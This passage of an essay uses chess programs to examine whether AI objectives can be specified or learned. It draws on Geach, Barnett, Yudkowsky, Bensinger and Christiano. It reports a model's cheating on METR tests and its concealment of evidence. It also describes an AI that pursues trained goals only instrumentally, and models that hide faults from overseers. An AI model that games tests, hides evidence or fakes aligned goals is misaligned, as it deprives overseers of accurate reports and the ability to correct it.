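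Yudkowsky admits that unbounded solutions have their own dangers. Nobody can run them, so mistakes are easier to miss, and a theorist can hide the hard part of a problem in a term that nobody knows how to calculate.

The history of chess also supports a weaker conclusion than his. Exhaustive search doesn't help at queen odds, and Leela's developers found good moves by making assumptions about the opponent. But they did need the rule that determines who won. So an AI designer may not need a perfect program, but would still need some way to tell success from failure.

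### Good for what?

The philosopher Peter Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), gives a reason to doubt that anyone could fill in the missing module. If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. Nobody can learn that something is a good car by combining separate observations that it is good and that it is a car, because the standard for "good" depends on the noun that follows, as the standard for "big" does in "big flea".

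Geach didn't think this made "good" vague or a matter of taste. He compared it to squaring. No single multiplier gives the square of every number, yet each number has a definite square. Similarly, someone who understands cricket but doesn't care about it can still say what makes a good batting wicket. Chess programmers could make progress because the rules of chess give "good move" a definite sense.

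That sense doesn't carry over to other nouns. Geach points out that a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move isn't therefore a good human act. A father who checkmates his six-year-old in four moves may have played four good moves without acting well. Some nouns, such as "event", are too empty to supply any standard. Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living organism, but it suited his wish to be worshipped as a god. It could also be judged as a good or bad act by his murderers, but Geach thought it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad *event*.

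If he is right, a designer who wants a score for every possible state of the world is asking for something that doesn't exist. It would make more sense to build a good translator or a good research assistant, since those nouns imply standards. Other philosophers, including Charles Pigden, reply that "good" can also have a sense that doesn't depend on a noun. A role also doesn't limit a system's side effects. An assistant that acts throughout an economy will change many things that its job description doesn't mention, and someone will have to decide whether those changes are acceptable.

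Geach also noticed that people speak of *a* good move but *the* right move. He thought this habit did harm in ethics. Someone who looks for the right act on every occasion may decide that, all things considered, they should have an innocent person executed, which someone who simply avoids evil acts won't consider. A program that always picks the highest-scoring option is in the same position, because it will do anything that scores high enough.

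*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly proposes that AI safety should rest mainly on systems rejecting options for rogue behaviour, and much less on systems wanting the same long-term outcomes as people do. Their reasons for refusing needn't resemble human ones, but those reasons have to make them refuse for every dangerous input they actually meet.

### Learning the standard from people

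Nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for Go, but AlphaZero learned one from self-play. Perhaps a machine could learn human values in a similar way, so that nobody has to write them down. MIRI itself argues in its technical agenda that values should be learned. It compares this to recognizing cats in images, where writing a rule by hand is implausibly difficult but a system can learn from examples.

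Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that language models had already done much of this. Earlier writers had worried about machines that take instructions too literally. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the problem with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives sensible answers to moral questions.

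Barnett distinguished a machine that merely understands human values, and might lie about them or stay silent, from one that gives its judgements openly, as GPT-4 does. A future version of GPT-4 could therefore serve as a function that scores outcomes about as well as an average person would. Barnett claimed that MIRI had described two hard problems, writing an adequate objective and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

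In the terms used for chess programs, Barnett's function is an estimate, possibly an excellent one, of what people would say. But it was trained to match what people write and approve of, and no final result, like the outcome of a chess game, would show when everyone is wrong.

### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the difficult part is giving it the right preferences, and the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but don't solve the main problem. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, also thought an AI could learn about values from Wikipedia and from watching people, and that "the hard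 bit is in making it care".

Barnett answered that he had explicitly said the same about MIRI's expectations in his post. Another participant suggested that the remaining dispute was whether a designer could now replace a long description of human values with a short instruction to ask a language model what is good. A critic pointed out that an instruction to phone a random person and ask is just as short, and nobody thinks it would help. A defender replied that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model can be part of the system and use all the information the system has.

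Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, expected preferences to be harder to instill in an AI than knowledge. He wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because a fault in its reasoning about chemistry will probably spoil its reasoning about other things too. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare can predict the world just as well as one that does. Similarly, Samuel's checkers program would have kept getting better at losing if the sign of its main term had been reversed.

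A participant called 1a3orn objected that training can penalize bad conduct as well as factual errors. If half of a system's training examples reward good conduct, the system loses as much by behaving badly as by getting facts wrong. Trainers can also make the feedback more precise. For example, once the system has learned not to lie, they can correct it in the rare cases where lying would be right.

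Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose trainers want it to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, but which actually wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds now will let it calculate more digits later, it will make diamonds, and training will not favor an AI that actually wants diamonds over this one. Similarly, two chess programs that choose the same moves in every training game get the same scores, even if they would play differently in a position that neither has encountered.

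One later reviewer thought the discussion had made almost no progress, and much of it was about what people had meant years before. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. On the other side, Barnett admitted a year later that he had been careless with his wording. He still thought that language models usually do what their users intend, which people would not have expected from the old stories about literal-minded machines.

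GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, and its attempts to conceal evidence, don't fit either account neatly. A model that hides evidence probably has some idea of what people would object to, which supports Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. But the tests used difficult, scored tasks, so they provide little evidence of how often a model departs from its user's wishes in ordinary work.

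### Thinking longer

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a way to use learned judgement without first writing down a reward. He started from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program and a forerunner of AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, it searches to improve on the moves its network suggests, then trains the network to match the result, so the search and the network both grow stronger with each round.

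Christiano proposed doing the same with a system that answers questions:

1. Start with a weak system whose answers reflect what people want.
2. Let it think longer, for example by splitting a hard question into parts and answering each part separately.
3. Train it to give the resulting answer directly.
4. Repeat with the stronger system.

The method needs a starting system that is, in Christiano's words, "close enough to being aligned", and a way for that system to think longer without distorting its aims. He ruled out the Go program's kind of search here because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

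Whether thinking longer makes a system more accurate depends on its initial error rate and on whether its errors are independent. Suppose it gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and thinking longer means answering each question three times and taking the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the error rate falls to 2.8%, and then to 0.2% if training teaches the system to reproduce the majority answers perfectly and the process repeats. If the system makes the same mistake every time, the rate stays at 10%. If it starts with a 60% error rate, voting with independent errors raises the rate to 65%.

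Charlie Steiner commented that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the program's evaluations tied to real results. Christiano agreed that the Go program is "better-grounded" in this sense than his method is in general. Another commenter thought step 3 was the hardest, because training can produce a system that copies the answers correctly but behaves differently elsewhere. Yudkowsky objected that a system built from well-meaning parts can still do harm if each part handles too little of the work to identify its overall purpose. In 2017, Christiano himself put the chance of success at "perhaps as high as 50%".

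### Is there anything like checkmate?

*Computation Chess and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts chess, which is finite and well defined, with natural language, where objectives are diffuse. Many human goals seem more like language. A few tasks have a clear ending, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. Others only appear to have one, as OpenAI found when engineers examined its programming tests closely.

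Losing may be easier to define than winning. Yudkowsky's minimum for success is an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and people with very different ideas of a good future can agree on that. But chess programs learn from millions of lost games, and nobody can collect examples of an AI killing everyone. A short list of disasters also doesn't rank the remaining outcomes.

Researchers could gather evidence by asking people with different views to judge the same finished cases, such as a hospital's treatment of a patient or a city's new road plan, first from a summary and again after months of study. If their verdicts move closer together, a designer could use later judgements to correct earlier ones, as game results are used to correct a chess evaluation. If they still disagree, as the reviewers did over chess puzzles, the designer will have to choose whose judgement to use.

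### Does learned judgement hold up?

Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement from an AI than people have. One critic replied that human-level judgement might be enough for present systems, but that a more powerful optimizer needs a more exact objective. The reward-model experiments, in which quality rose and then fell as optimization continued, support the critic's view. So does the case of KataGo, which played far better than any person but lost to an opponent that searched for its blind spot.

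The damage from a small error probably depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky has argued that a nearly correct description of human values could lead to a nearly worthless future. If it left out boredom, for instance, the future it ranked best might be a single perfect experience, repeated forever. The researcher Katja Grace replied that such examples involve quite specific kinds of "slightly different" values. In chess, a program that values a bishop at 3.1 pawns instead of 3 will play almost as well, but one that ignores king safety will lose many games. Nobody knows which kind of error would be more common in a learned model of human values.

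The most direct test would be to optimize hard for a language model's approval, then have people study the results for far longer than the model did. The important question is whether better models let the optimization go further before quality falls, and whether the models improve faster than the optimizers do. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post said he would change his mind if there were language models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules, even without separate filters on their inputs and outputs.

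### Can people correct it in time?

A chess developer finds mistakes when the program loses games. Bensinger noted that trainers can't learn this way from an AI that destroys the world, because nobody would be left to give it a low score. Barnett's supporters answer that AI has developed more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and that people can learn something about stronger systems from weaker ones. Those lessons help if the small failures resemble the large ones and people notice them.

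Wiener's bottle factory example suggests measuring two lengths of time. The first is how long a system pursues something unintended before somebody notices. The second is how long it would need to do irreversible damage. Developers could estimate the first by secretly giving a system a known fault and timing how long their colleagues take to find it. If that time shrinks from one model to the next while the systems also get faster, people's ability to correct them may be keeping up with their speed. A fall in reported incidents would be weaker evidence, since it could also mean that a model has learned to hide its behaviour.
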